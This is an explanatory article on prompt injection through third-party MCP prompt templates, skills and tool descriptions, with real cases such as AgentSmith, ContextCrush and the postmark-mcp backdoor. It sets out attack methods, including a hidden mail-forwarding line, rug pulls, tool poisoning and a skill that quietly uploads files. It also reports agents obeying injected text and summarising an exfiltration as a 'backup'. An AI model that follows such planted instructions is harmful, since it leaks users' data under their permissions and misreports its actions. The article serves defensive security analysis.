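# Prompt Injection Through Third-Party Prompt Templates, and Whether Classifiers Can Filter It

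## What is a third-party prompt template, and how does it reach the model?

A prompt template is a prewritten prompt with blanks that an application fills in before sending it to a language model. A sales team's template might begin "Summarise the account of" and leave a blank for the customer's name. Many companies write their own templates, while others get them from a software vendor whose product they already use or from a public library on the web. A third-party prompt is any template or other instruction text that comes from outside the organisation whose application runs it.

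The origin of a prompt starts to matter once a company connects the model to its own systems. A model that can open customer records and send mail does so when instructed, with the permissions of the employee who started the task. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore influence which records the model opens and where it sends the mail.

Such prompts often reach the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to servers that offer tools, data and prompt templates. By July 2026, its main software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release post for that month's revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds inflate such counts, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users, but it is far more than a handful of experimenters would produce.

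### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word or a fragment of a rare one. The model then produces its reply one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The company's standing rules, the conversation so far, any documents and the latest question must all fit inside it to influence the reply.

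Chat applications keep a conversation as a list of messages, and each message carries a role. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a developers' guide from a company that distributes open models, describes the three common ones. A "system" message holds directives on how the model should act and usually comes first; the application's owner normally writes it. A "user" message comes from the person using the application, and an "assistant" message from the model. (The "chat template" of the title is a formatting recipe for this list, a different thing from a prompt template.)

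Before each reply, software converts the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers that show where each user or assistant turn begins. Hugging Face describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Two chat models trained from the same base model can use quite different markers for the same roles. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Roles are conventions that a model learns in training. They can affect how it treats a passage, sometimes strongly, but they don't enforce any separation between passages.

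A tool call is a reply that makes other software do something, while an ordinary reply is only text. *Sampling*, a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, gives an example in which someone asks about the weather in Paris and London, and the model has a tool named `get_weather`. The model writes two short structured requests, each with the tool's name and a city. The software around it runs the tool, gets back 18°C and partly cloudy for Paris and 15°C and rain for London, adds both results to the sequence as a new message, and runs the model again. The model then writes its answer. An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to read files, query databases or send mail, and it may repeat this loop many times before it finishes. In the weather example, the results come back in a message with the role "user", the same as the human's question, although some model providers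 have a separate role for tool results.

Since everything ends up in one sequence, a sentence from any source can work as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this to get a model to follow instructions that the user and the application's owner did not authorise. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes into the prompt. A familiar example is a visitor telling a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in data that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, an employee asks for a summary of their inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward all the others.

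A malicious template doesn't fit well into either direct or indirect prompt injection. Its text enters as part of the prompt, as a direct attacker's would, but the person who invokes it is the victim and has usually never seen it.

### An MCP prompt, step by step

For example, a company's salespeople might use an AI assistant, an agent that can read customer records and send email. A vendor runs an MCP server for its customers, which supplies, among other things, a template called "summarise this account". The company's assistant application contains the MCP client that communicates with this server.

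Someone first has to connect the application to the server, and applications tend to raise the question of trust at this point. According to the user documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a dialog appears when a user starts a server for the first time, and the user must confirm that they trust it. Users who start the server directly from its configuration file get no dialog. Anthropic, in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, tells users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it. In both cases, the user judges the server as a whole, before the application has fetched the text of any template.

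Once connected, the client sends the server a `prompts/list` request, and the server returns a list of prompts. According to Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026), the specification page for this feature, each entry has a name and may have a display title, a description, icons and a list of arguments, which are the blanks in the template. The page's example, `code_review`, has a one-line description and one required argument, the code to review. The list does not include the wording of the prompts. For the sales assistant, the entry would have a name, a description such as "Summarises a customer account" and one argument, the customer.

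The client can now show the prompts in a menu. In Claude Code, a user who types a slash sees each MCP prompt listed by server and prompt name. Microsoft's VS Code has a similar menu, and its announcement of the feature said that server prompts would appear right next to the ones users had defined themselves (VS Code, 2025). The salesperson in the example types a slash, picks "summarise this account" and enters a customer's name.

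The client then sends a second request, `prompts/get`, with the prompt's name and the arguments. In MCP, the server fills in the template, so the client never handles the template itself. This differs from the usual idea of a template, in which the application holds the text and fills in the gaps. In the specification's example, the client sends two lines of Python and receives one finished message, with the role "user", that asks for a review, followed by the same two lines.

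The server's author decides how the server responds to a request for a prompt. In the official Python kit for the Model Context Protocol, a developer creates a prompt from a function, and if the function returns a plain string, the kit turns it into a user message. The function can run any code before it returns, such as looking up the time or the customer. VS Code presented this as an attraction, saying that the prompts "aren't static templates" and that servers can tailor them to the state of the user's project. A server can therefore return different text on different days, or to different customers, under the same name in the same menu.

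Finally, the client inserts the returned messages. Anthropic says that in Claude Code the results are "injected directly into the conversation". The sales assistant's model then receives the company's system message, any earlier conversation between the salesperson and the assistant, and the vendor's text after a marker that opens a user's turn. The model calls the tool that reads the customer's record, the application runs it, and the model writes the summary.

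Applications differ on several of these points because the maintainers let client developers choose the interface. LeanMCP, which publishes documentation for MCP server developers, notes that some clients let the agent find and use prompts automatically, without the user choosing them. Microsoft's newer Copilot sessions, by contrast, have no menu of server prompts, and VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* directs authors to package their workflows as skills instead.

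### What the specification settles and what it leaves open

The maintainers describe MCP prompts as "user-controlled". The July 2026 specification explains that this phrase concerns who decides when to use a prompt, "not who authors its content", and that the server defines the content. The November 2025 revision said only that users should be able to select prompts explicitly (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The mechanism was the same then, but anyone who relied on the earlier wording may have thought that users controlled the content, and so inferred more protection than there was.

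Message roles also fail to show who wrote the text. Each message that a server returns must have the role "user" or "assistant". Neither role identifies text as coming from a server, so the vendor's words carry the same label as the salesperson's own. The server cannot use the "system" role here, which limits its influence because that role usually holds the owner's rules. But it can use "assistant" to insert text where the model's own earlier replies would appear. Sample code in Microsoft's guide does this with a harmless greeting to a new team member. The technique also has honest uses, such as showing the model what a good answer looks like. Hugging Face describes a related technique, in which a developer writes the opening of a reply and the model continues it.

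According to the Model Context Protocol, a returned message can contain an image, a sound recording or an embedded document instead of text. It can also contain only a link to a resource, which the client may fetch later. A check that reads only the message's text would miss instructions delivered in any of these ways.

Under the specification, a server may change the set of prompts it offers, and if it has declared support for change notices, it should send one to subscribed clients. List responses also carry a lifetime, ten minutes in the specification's example, after which a client should not assume its copy is current. These rules apply to the list of prompts, but a prompt's entry in that list has no field for a version number or a fingerprint of the text, so a vendor can rewrite the text without changing the entry. The July 2026 changelog from Model Context Protocol lists the responses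 that must now carry a lifetime, and the response to `prompts/get` is not among them.

A client cannot easily detect changes to a template by saving the texts it receives and comparing them, because the server fills in the blanks before returning each text. Texts for two customers will differ even if the template has not changed, and the client has no unfilled template to show which differences come from the customer's name.

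The specification page for prompts has one sentence on security, which says that implementations "must" carefully validate all prompt inputs and outputs to prevent injection attacks or unauthorised access to resources. This is the protocol's strongest form of requirement, and it applies to clients as well as servers. But the page does not explain how to meet it, since it neither defines a valid output nor gives clients a test for telling an injected instruction from the ordinary instructions that make up every prompt. It also does not explicitly require applications to show the returned text to the user before the model receives it, though a careful client will.

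Suppose the vendor in the example publishes a later version of "summarise this account" that adds only a final instruction to mail a copy of each summary to an address at the vendor "for audit". The name, description and argument stay the same, so the server has no change in the list to announce. The salesperson picks the command from the menu as usual, and the client inserts the new text as a user message. The assistant reads the customer's record and writes the summary. If it also follows the added instruction, it calls the mail tool and sends the summary outside the company.

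Nobody had to break into anything at the company. The salesperson has the right to read the record and send mail, and the assistant did both on her behalf. Whether she gets a chance to stop the mail depends on the application and its settings. Some clients ask the user to confirm each tool call, but the VS Code guide warns authors not to assume that every call will require confirmation, since this depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and what the user has approved before. Even a confirmation box would help only if she noticed an unfamiliar address in it and questioned it.

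### Other ways in

A user picks a command to invoke an MCP prompt, but instruction text from outside also reaches models without the user choosing anything.

Some third-party templates come from public prompt hubs such as LangSmith's, which are websites where people publish templates for others to load into their own applications. A developer typically selects a template while building an application. The application's users then run the template without knowing that it came from a stranger.

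A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent chooses to load when a task seems to call for it. Anthropic's *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* says that a server's own instructions should cover how to use its tools correctly, while a skill should cover how to use them in a particular process. For example, the instructions from a server for Salesforce, the customer database, might explain how to write a query, and a skill would specify which records to check first and how to compare them with recent Slack conversations. A third-party skill can therefore govern a whole working procedure. Skills and servers are also becoming less separate, because a Model Context Protocol working group has finalised an official extension for distributing skills through the protocol.

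Tool descriptions attract less notice than either. A model needs a description of a tool to use it, so the client places one, written by the server's author, in the context window. Servers can also supply general instructions about themselves. Claude Code loads these instructions and the names of the tools at the start of every session, and by default it cuts off the instructions at 4,096 characters. Full tool descriptions, limited to 16,384 characters, normally load only when the model searches for a tool, but an author can mark a tool so that its description loads at the start unless the user's settings override this. The vendor in the example could therefore put about 4,000 characters of its own text in front of the model in every session without offering a prompt, and the line about audit copies would take up perhaps a hundred of them.

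MCP has one more route, called sampling. Normally the client asks the server for something, but with sampling, a server handling a client's request can ask the client to run a prompt on the client's model and send back the result. The server writes the messages and may propose a system prompt, which the client can change or ignore. The server may also define tools for the model to call, if the client supports this. The original purpose was to let servers use a language model without an account with a model provider.

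The Model Context Protocol specification gives much more safety guidance for sampling than for prompts, although both send a server's text to the client's model. For sampling, it says that a human should always be able to deny a request, and that applications should let users view and edit the prompt before it goes to the model and review the response before it goes back. These recommendations are weaker than the "must" in the sentence about prompts, but a developer can act on them directly. The specification doesn't recommend a similar review for prompts.

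The maintainers deprecated sampling in the revision of 28 July 2026. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) gives their reasons. Sampling is complex to implement correctly, since a client needs human approval, logic for choosing a model, security measures and support for repeated tool calls. Few clients had adopted it since November 2024, and servers that need a language model can connect to a provider directly. Sampling still works for now, but new implementations should not adopt it. The earliest it can be removed is in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *Deprecated Features*, 2026). Prompts are staying, and Van Gent counted them, together with tools and resources, as part of the core interaction model that defines the protocol.

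## Why is an instruction from outside riskier than data from outside?

The vendor's line about audit copies could also reach the sales assistant by email. A stranger puts the line at the end of a message to the salesperson and waits for her to ask for a summary of her inbox. The wording, the model and the mail tool are the same as before, but this attack is harder because the model receives the line as part of the material to summarise. The attack works only if the model treats the line as a request.

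How much of an obstacle this is depends on training. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model does not. Developers have tried to add this distinction by training models to give real instructions priority over text in data that only looks like instructions, and by marking data so that the model can recognise it. These measures are imperfect, but they at least discourage the model from obeying the email, because the application knows that an email is data and can label it accordingly.

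The application gives the vendor's template the opposite label by inserting it as a user's turn, which is where models learn to look for their task. Even a model trained so well that it always obeyed the user's turn and never obeyed commands anywhere else would ignore any commands in the email but follow the whole template, including the line about audit copies.

### A deputy with two masters

The vendor has no access to the customer's record or the company's mail system, but the assistant can use both with the salesperson's permissions. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program like this, whose authority is misused by a party that lacks it.

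The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler there that had permission to write files in its own directory so it could record usage statistics. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify which one's authority it was using for a given file.

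His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would supply a token for the output file instead of its name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. David C doubts that any such remedy exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". He advises designers to limit what the system can do and, if the remaining risk is too high, not to use a language model.

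He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This causes little trouble with an email, since a model doesn't need the mail tool to summarise a stranger's message. But it would stop the product from working with the vendor's template, because the template exists to read customer records and the vendor has no right to read them. A company can get a summary of outside data without giving that data any authority, but an outside instruction is useful only if the model carries it out with somebody's authority.

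Hardy distinguished the confused deputy from the Trojan horse, a program that uses the authority of the person who runs it against her. A malicious template resembles both, because the salesperson runs it herself, as she would a Trojan horse, but it does its harm through an honest assistant that cannot reliably tell her wishes from the vendor's.

### One approval, many runs

An email does harm only if a task reads it while the model has useful tools available, but a template runs whenever a user selects it, which is when that user has a customer's record to work on. If forty salespeople each summarise five accounts a day, the audit line runs two hundred times a day.

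The text may also have been harmless when the company approved it. In a rug pull, someone publishes a safe tool or prompt, waits until people trust it, and then makes it harmful. Willison (2025) relays an example of a tool that looks safe on day one but by day seven is sending the user's API keys (the passwords that programs use) to an attacker. An attacker can also take over an honest supplier's account and send out a malicious change as a routine update to people who already trust the supplier.

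Rug pulls work because text can change after it is approved without losing the approval. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that approval attaches to a skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its text, so an altered skill inherits the approval, which also lasts from one session to the next. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) similarly notes that MCP cannot pin tool descriptions to a version, so a server that passed an audit may behave quite differently later. An MCP server composes a prompt template's text for each request, so it could even send the security team a clean copy and the sales team a different one.

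| | Injected email or web page | MCP prompt template | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position in the context** | Inside a document or tool result, which the application can mark as data | Usually a user's turn, the same as the user's own request | Name and description in the system prompt from the start; the body when the model loads it |
| **Authority** | None intended; it gains the user's permissions only if the model obeys it | The user's permissions, by design | The user's permissions, by design |
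| **Persistence** | Acts when a task reads it | Acts each time any user selects it | Stays installed across sessions and acts whenever the model judges it relevant |
| **Who can alter the text** | The sender, before sending; a web page's owner, at any time | The server's author, at any time, or anyone who takes over the server | The author, through an update, or anyone who takes over the author's account |
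| **What a reviewer sees** | A command where none belongs, if it is visible at all | A name, a description and the arguments; the wording only in filled-in copies | The whole folder, but not what its scripts download later |

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*) reported the rug pull to the maintainers of an MCP software kit, who rejected the report. The maintainers replied that protection comes from the host application's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls". They are right about the notification, since a malicious server is unlikely to announce its own change, but their answer relies heavily on the dialog box that asks a user to approve an action.

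### The October 2025 skills demonstration

That box failed in a small experiment by Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*. They took a skill that Anthropic had published for editing PowerPoint files and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. They also supplied the script, which uploaded the presentation to an outside server. They then asked Claude Code to change a slide.

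The agent asked for permission once to use the skill and twice to run Python commands, which slide editing typically requires. The researchers chose the option to allow the action and not ask again. The backup script was also a Python command, so the earlier approval usually covered it, and the file left the machine without another permission request. In its closing summary, the agent reported that it had made a backup.

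Each approval covered a type of command, and the harmful command was of the same type as the legitimate ones. Reading more closely might not have helped much, because the user would have seen a call to a backup script with an ordinary name. The upload could have gone into the skill's own instructions, but Schmotz and colleagues note that a separate script makes the agent's output look less suspicious. It made no difference whether the added instruction was in the skill's description or its body. The researchers add that attackers who hide instructions in emails or websites may need many attempts to find wording that works, whereas a model typically reads every line of a skill as an instruction.

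Claude's web interface stopped the first version of the attack because it allowed outgoing traffic only to services that distribute software packages. The researchers then changed the skill so that the agent's reply contained a link whose address included a password from the last slide. Opening the link would leak the password. The network rule worked without analyzing any text, yet it made the attack depend on an extra click from the user.

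The paper doesn't report the number of trials or a success rate, so it shows only that the attack is possible. It also assumes that the user doesn't check every line of the skill and is willing to stop the agent from asking for permission. Both assumptions are plausible for someone who wants a slide changed. The underlying weakness, as Li and colleagues describe it, is that people approve a skill based on its description, but the approval can extend to anything the agent is able to do.

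### Measurements on tool descriptions

The larger measurements concern tool descriptions, which also reach the model unchecked. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named attacks that use them "tool poisoning". In *MCPTox* (2025), Wang, Gao and colleagues then built an early benchmark from 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. For each test, they added one tool with a malicious description, gave the agent an innocent request and recorded which tool it tried to call. *MCPTox* reports 1,348 cases, although *The Model Context Problem*, a later commentary, puts the number at 1,312.

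The added tool never had to run. Its description instructed the agent to misuse one of the legitimate tools, for example by changing the recipient whenever it sent an email. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 settings (16 models, four of them tested with reasoning both on and off). OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%. Attacks that changed a detail of an action the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious text and carried on with the user's request. Adding the classic instruction to ignore all previous instructions raised the average success rate by only 2.6 percentage points, so most of the effect came from descriptions that read like ordinary rules.

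One result from Wang and colleagues complicates this argument. They took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in data, and moved them into tool descriptions. On the smallest Qwen3 model, with reasoning on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, against 41.8% for malicious instructions written specifically for tool descriptions. The researchers suggest that an instruction in a tool's output is the most recent text the model has read, while one in a description is an item in a long list, with no indication of when it applies. Their own descriptions included a trigger and a plausible reason. An attacker therefore gains little from placing text among the instructions unless it is also relevant to the current task. A prompt template should easily meet that condition, since the client inserts it when the user wants its task done.

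Newer models differ widely in how often these attacks succeed. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models through 12 agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to connect models to tools. They let the tools run and set up a server to catch stolen data. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a result, with rates from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. An attack counted as a success if the agent made a call that served the attacker or if the server received a request. The secret verifiably reached the server in only 12.1% of successes. None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence, and nine of them had almost the same overall success rate.

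Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, but this no longer holds as a general rule. In the 2026 study, Anthropic's three newest models were all below 2%, while its older Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were at 14.5% and 12.5%. Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, at 43.7% against 21.6%. Refusals have also become common in the best models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused explicitly in 223 of 530 runs, far more than the 2025 figures would have suggested.

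The fall from 36.5% to 22.9% is not good evidence of a trend. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in the first study and 3.6% in the second, so the choice of test can matter more than the passage of a year. The second study also did not check whether each model could finish the tasks without an attack, and a model that seldom completes a tool call will look resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli add that their scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data. Recognizing an attack does not guarantee resistance either, since in 4 of the 10 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

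Progress appears uneven in a related setting. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three later models on attacks through tools that web pages offer to agents using WebMCP, a proposed standard. The average success rate of one attack that relied on the wording of a description fell from 74% with the older models to 59% with the later ones, and the rate for another fell from 35% to 17%. Attacks that exploited the protocol itself still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

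Neither MCPTox nor the July 2026 study tested prompt templates, and Shaikh and Montaruli had no way to test them in any of the 12 frameworks. The recent improvement may not carry over to templates. Opus 4.8 cited the poisoned description in its refusals, which suggests that it was reacting to a command in a place meant for describing a tool. It would not have that clue in a template, because templates are meant to contain commands.

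### Companies already run other people's code

One objection is that third-party prompts pose no new risk, because companies install software from strangers every day, and a malicious library can read customer records and send mail as well as any prompt can. Several suppliers take this position. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, told Shaikh and Montaruli that users should vet outside MCP servers as they would any other outside interface. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes servers as trusted.

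The sceptic could add that a malicious prompt is in one respect less dangerous than malicious code, because code simply runs, while a prompt has to pass through a model that may refuse it. Miessler's *MCPs are just other people's prompts and other people's APIs* accepts that everyone runs other people's code, but answers that MCP also involves a prompt the customer can't see, audit or control. That claim is too strong for templates, since the finished text passes through the customer's own client, which could record it. A better reply is to ask which of the controls companies use on code would still work on prompts.

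Some defenses used for ordinary software would also work for templates. A company can review a template before anyone uses it. A digital signature can show who published the text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher meant well. Version pinning, which accepts only the exact version that passed review, would stop most rug pulls. Shaikh and Montaruli propose that frameworks store a hash of each tool description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and reject or flag any later mismatch. The same check would work on a skill's folder. For an MCP template, the vendor would first have to release the unfilled text. As with ordinary software, pinning does not cover anything a script downloads after the review.

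Prompts differ from code most in how hard they are to review. A programming language has a defined grammar, so a reviewer can search a program for the commands that open a network connection and get a fairly dependable list, unless the author has disguised them. English has no such list of commands. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that searched tool descriptions for commands next to tool names or web addresses, for encoded text and for unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and missed others that phrased the command as a statement of policy or put it in another language. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they legitimately told the model to use a neighbouring tool.

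Prompts also come without binding permissions. ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way of connecting outside services, had to list their operations in a file that limited what they could do, and OpenAI reviewed them before publication. A skill may name the tools it needs, but Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies this list while Anthropic's kit for building agents does not read it. An MCP prompt has no field for such a list. Many software libraries also declare no permissions and run with all the rights of the program that loads them, but engineers can work out much of what a library needs from its code.

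A program given the same inputs generally does the same thing, and engineers investigate when it doesn't. A prompt's effect also depends on the model, the other tools available and the rest of the conversation. In the July 2026 study, one set of scenarios produced success rates from under 1% to almost 50% depending on the model. For Llama 4 Maverick alone, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points among the nine frameworks that looked alike on average. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran the whole set twice, with the same code and model versions, 6.5% of the individual results changed. A company that has reviewed, signed and pinned a template would therefore need to test it again whenever it changes the model or connects another tool, and even a clean result would cover only a sample of what the template can do.

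## What has already gone wrong with prompts supplied by third parties?

The sales assistant and its vendor are an invented example. The closest real cases come from LangSmith, the company LangChain's platform for building and testing applications that use language models. Anyone can publish a prompt on LangSmith's public hub for others to load. Researchers have found two serious flaws in how LangSmith handled strangers' prompts, and an attacker could use either one to do harm without writing a suspicious sentence.

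### AgentSmith

A prompt on the hub can include settings as well as text. One setting specified the server that would run the prompt, so that developers could try it on any model that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Sasi Levi and Gal Moyal, of the security company Noma, realised that the author of a shared prompt could set this to the address of their own server.

The Hacker News, a security news site that received their report, describes the attack. A user finds the prompt on the hub, presses "Try It" and types a question. The question goes to the prompt author's server, a proxy that can forward the traffic to a real model and keep a copy. The copy could include the user's OpenAI API key and any documents, images or voice recordings. With the key, the attacker could run up the victim's bill or look for data the victim had stored with OpenAI. If the user then clones the prompt into a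 company workspace, the proxy setting comes with it, and the leak continues with no visible sign.

Alger (2025) reports in *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* that the researchers also showed the server could impersonate the model. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. If an application runs whatever tool calls the model returns, someone who can forge the model's replies can issue those calls directly, however well the real model resists injection.

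Noma published the flaw, which it named AgentSmith, in June 2025, with a score of 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). LangChain had already fixed it by then, because Noma had reported the problem on 29 October 2024. On 6 November, LangChain added a warning for users who try to clone a prompt with a custom proxy. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* also mentions permanent banners on the prompts' description pages, and quotes LangChain's statement that the flaw affected only people who chose to use a malicious public prompt, a small share of its users. Anyone with an account on the hub could have tried the attack, but Noma and LangChain found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*.

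No prompt-injection filter was in place, and one would have helped little. The attack was an address in the settings, so the text of the prompt could be harmless and even well written.

### Prompts as executable configuration

LangChain's warnings appeared on the website, but programs can also fetch prompts from the hub through LangSmith's software development kit. For another eighteen months, the kit did not distinguish a stranger's prompt from one belonging to the developer's own organisation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026), an entry dated 13 May in a database of software flaws, gives this problem a severity of 7.1.

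When a program asks the kit for a prompt, the kit downloads a manifest, a file that can hold the prompt's wording along with other parts of an application. The kit then turns the stored description of those parts back into working objects inside the developer's program. This step, called deserialization, is a well-known risk when the file comes from someone else, because whoever wrote the file influences what the program builds. GitLab classifies the flaw as deserialization of untrusted data.

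*PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of flaws in open-source software, gives the fullest account and advises treating prompts as "executable configuration rather than plain text". A manifest can choose the model, add headers to the requests sent to it, and set the address of the server that receives them. Setting that address allows the same attack as AgentSmith by a different method. A manifest can also supply the starting values for each object the kit builds. If the developer has switched on a particular option, it can even read the program's environment variables, where developers commonly keep API keys. None of this requires the manifest's author to break anything. LangChain built these features so that developers could share a complete working setup, but the kit also let strangers use them without telling the developer.

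The kit limited the kinds of object that a manifest could create, but it also allowed classes from LangChain's partners if a developer asked for the author's model settings along with the prompt. This was not the default, and OSV advises against requesting those settings for prompts from outside.

An attacker could also put instructions for the model in a manifest, which would be an ordinary prompt injection. The hub gives the attacker more to work with than MCP does because a manifest, unlike an MCP prompt, can contain a system message.

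An application was exposed if it fetched a public prompt by its owner and name, an untrustworthy or hijacked account had published or changed that prompt, and the application used it without checking it. The developer fully controlled only the last condition at the time of use, since an honest author's account can be hijacked at any moment.

LangChain's fix makes requests for another owner's public prompt fail by default, starting with version 0.8.0 of the Python kit and 0.6.0 of the JavaScript kit. A developer who wants such a prompt must set the flag `dangerously_pull_public_prompt` (`dangerouslyPullPublicPrompt` in JavaScript) to true. The advisory tells developers to do so only after reviewing the prompt's contents, and adds that trusting the account that published it is not enough.

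The flag's name is useful because it appears in the program's source code, where a colleague or an automated search can find it, unlike a dialog box that one person dismisses once. But the flag does not check the prompt, and it stays set when the prompt's owner later edits the text. A review on the day the developer sets the flag therefore does not protect against a rug pull unless the program always requests one fixed version of the prompt.

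Prompts from the developer's own organisation need no flag, but they are still not safe. Anyone who gets write access to the organisation's account, for instance through a leaked LangSmith key or a colleague's stolen login, can replace a prompt with a malicious one. The kit will fetch that prompt and build its objects without warning, which could send the application's traffic, including its credentials, to the attacker's server. According to OSV, this risk is the responsibility of the customer, who should protect the keys, control who can edit prompts and review each prompt as carefully as application code.

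Neither database entry names a victim, and the credit goes to an outside reporter. If the developer had added a text filter, it could have caught some malicious system messages, but only after the kit had built the objects. The kit builds them while fetching the prompt, before the application has any text to filter.

### ContextCrush

In the next case, the harmful part was plain language. Context7 is an MCP server, run by Upstash, that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that it had more than 8 million downloads and worked with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. Context7 also let a library's maintainer add "Custom Rules", instructions for any AI that reads the library's pages. A maintainer might use them to steer agents away from an outdated function.

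Noma, the company behind the AgentSmith report, found that Context7 delivered these rules to agents without sanitizing them. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits Eli Ainhorn of Noma with the discovery and describes how a malicious rule could make a connected agent read a developer's credential files, send the credentials to the attacker and delete other files. The attacker would never contact the victim, who would only have asked an agent for help with a library.

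A developer who connects Context7 decides to trust Upstash, but the rules come from whoever maintains each library. One approval therefore lets in instructions from many people whom neither the developer nor, perhaps, Upstash has assessed. The rules arrive as the result of a tool call, which an application could label as data. But that label would conflict with the feature's purpose, because the maintainers wrote the rules as instructions and the service exists partly to deliver them.

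The magazine called the flaw critical, while VulnCheck scored it 6.4, or medium. The breakdown of VulnCheck's score explains some of the difference. VulnCheck rated the harm to Context7 itself as none and the harm to connected systems as high, and it assumed that the attacker needs an account and that a user has to do something ordinary for the attack to work. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, did not list the flaw until August 2026, as *CVE-2026-75130*.

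ContextCrush, a research finding, is the case so far in which a text filter would have the best chance of working, because the attack consists entirely of text that passes through one company's service. The database entries describe the rules as unsanitized, so no effective filter was in place. A filter would have had to distinguish malicious rules from legitimate ones, even though both are commands to an agent.

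### The malicious mail server

The sales assistant's vendor had a real counterpart in September 2025, although the attacker used code instead of a prompt. A developer published postmark-mcp on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. The package was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that sent a blind copy of outgoing messages to an address he controlled.

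Koi, a security company, noticed the change and described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. By Koi's account, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository, released fifteen harmless versions under the same name and then added the line. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and said it had never published its own server on npm. When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply but deleted the package, which stopped new downloads but left installed copies running.

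The customers' confidential mail leaked, but nobody knows how much. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package and that they leaked between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It called this a guess, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth of them were in active use. Koi also sells a product that screens such packages, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, so the weekly figure probably doesn't reflect a steady stream of new users. Several downloads can also come from one organisation.

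Koi warned of tools that stay harmless for months before becoming malicious, but this one changed within days. The first version appeared on 15 September and the last on 17 September, according to *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* by Snyk, another security company. A long version history looks reassuring, but the developer produced all fifteen harmless versions in about two days. Snyk also reprinted the code of version 1.0.18. The extra recipient appears in the tool for ordinary messages but not in the second tool, which sends mail from Postmark's stored templates, so "every email" was probably an overstatement.

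A text filter would have found nothing, because the agent composed a normal email and called a normal tool, and the server added the extra address after the model had finished. The server's reply to the agent listed the recipient and the subject but not the copy. Snyk points out that the attack used a backdoor in code, not poisoned prompts. It belongs here because it shows what a hostile supplier did once it had a customer's trust, and because a prompt template with the audit line would produce nearly the same result. With the template, though, the extra address would appear in the model's tool call, where an attentive user or someone reading the logs could catch it.

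### Malicious skills in public registries

Skills provide the largest body of evidence about real attackers. Anyone can publish a skill in a public GitHub repository, and community registries index these repositories for users to search. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, about three months after Anthropic introduced the format. The skills came from two of these registries, neither of which vetted its listings.

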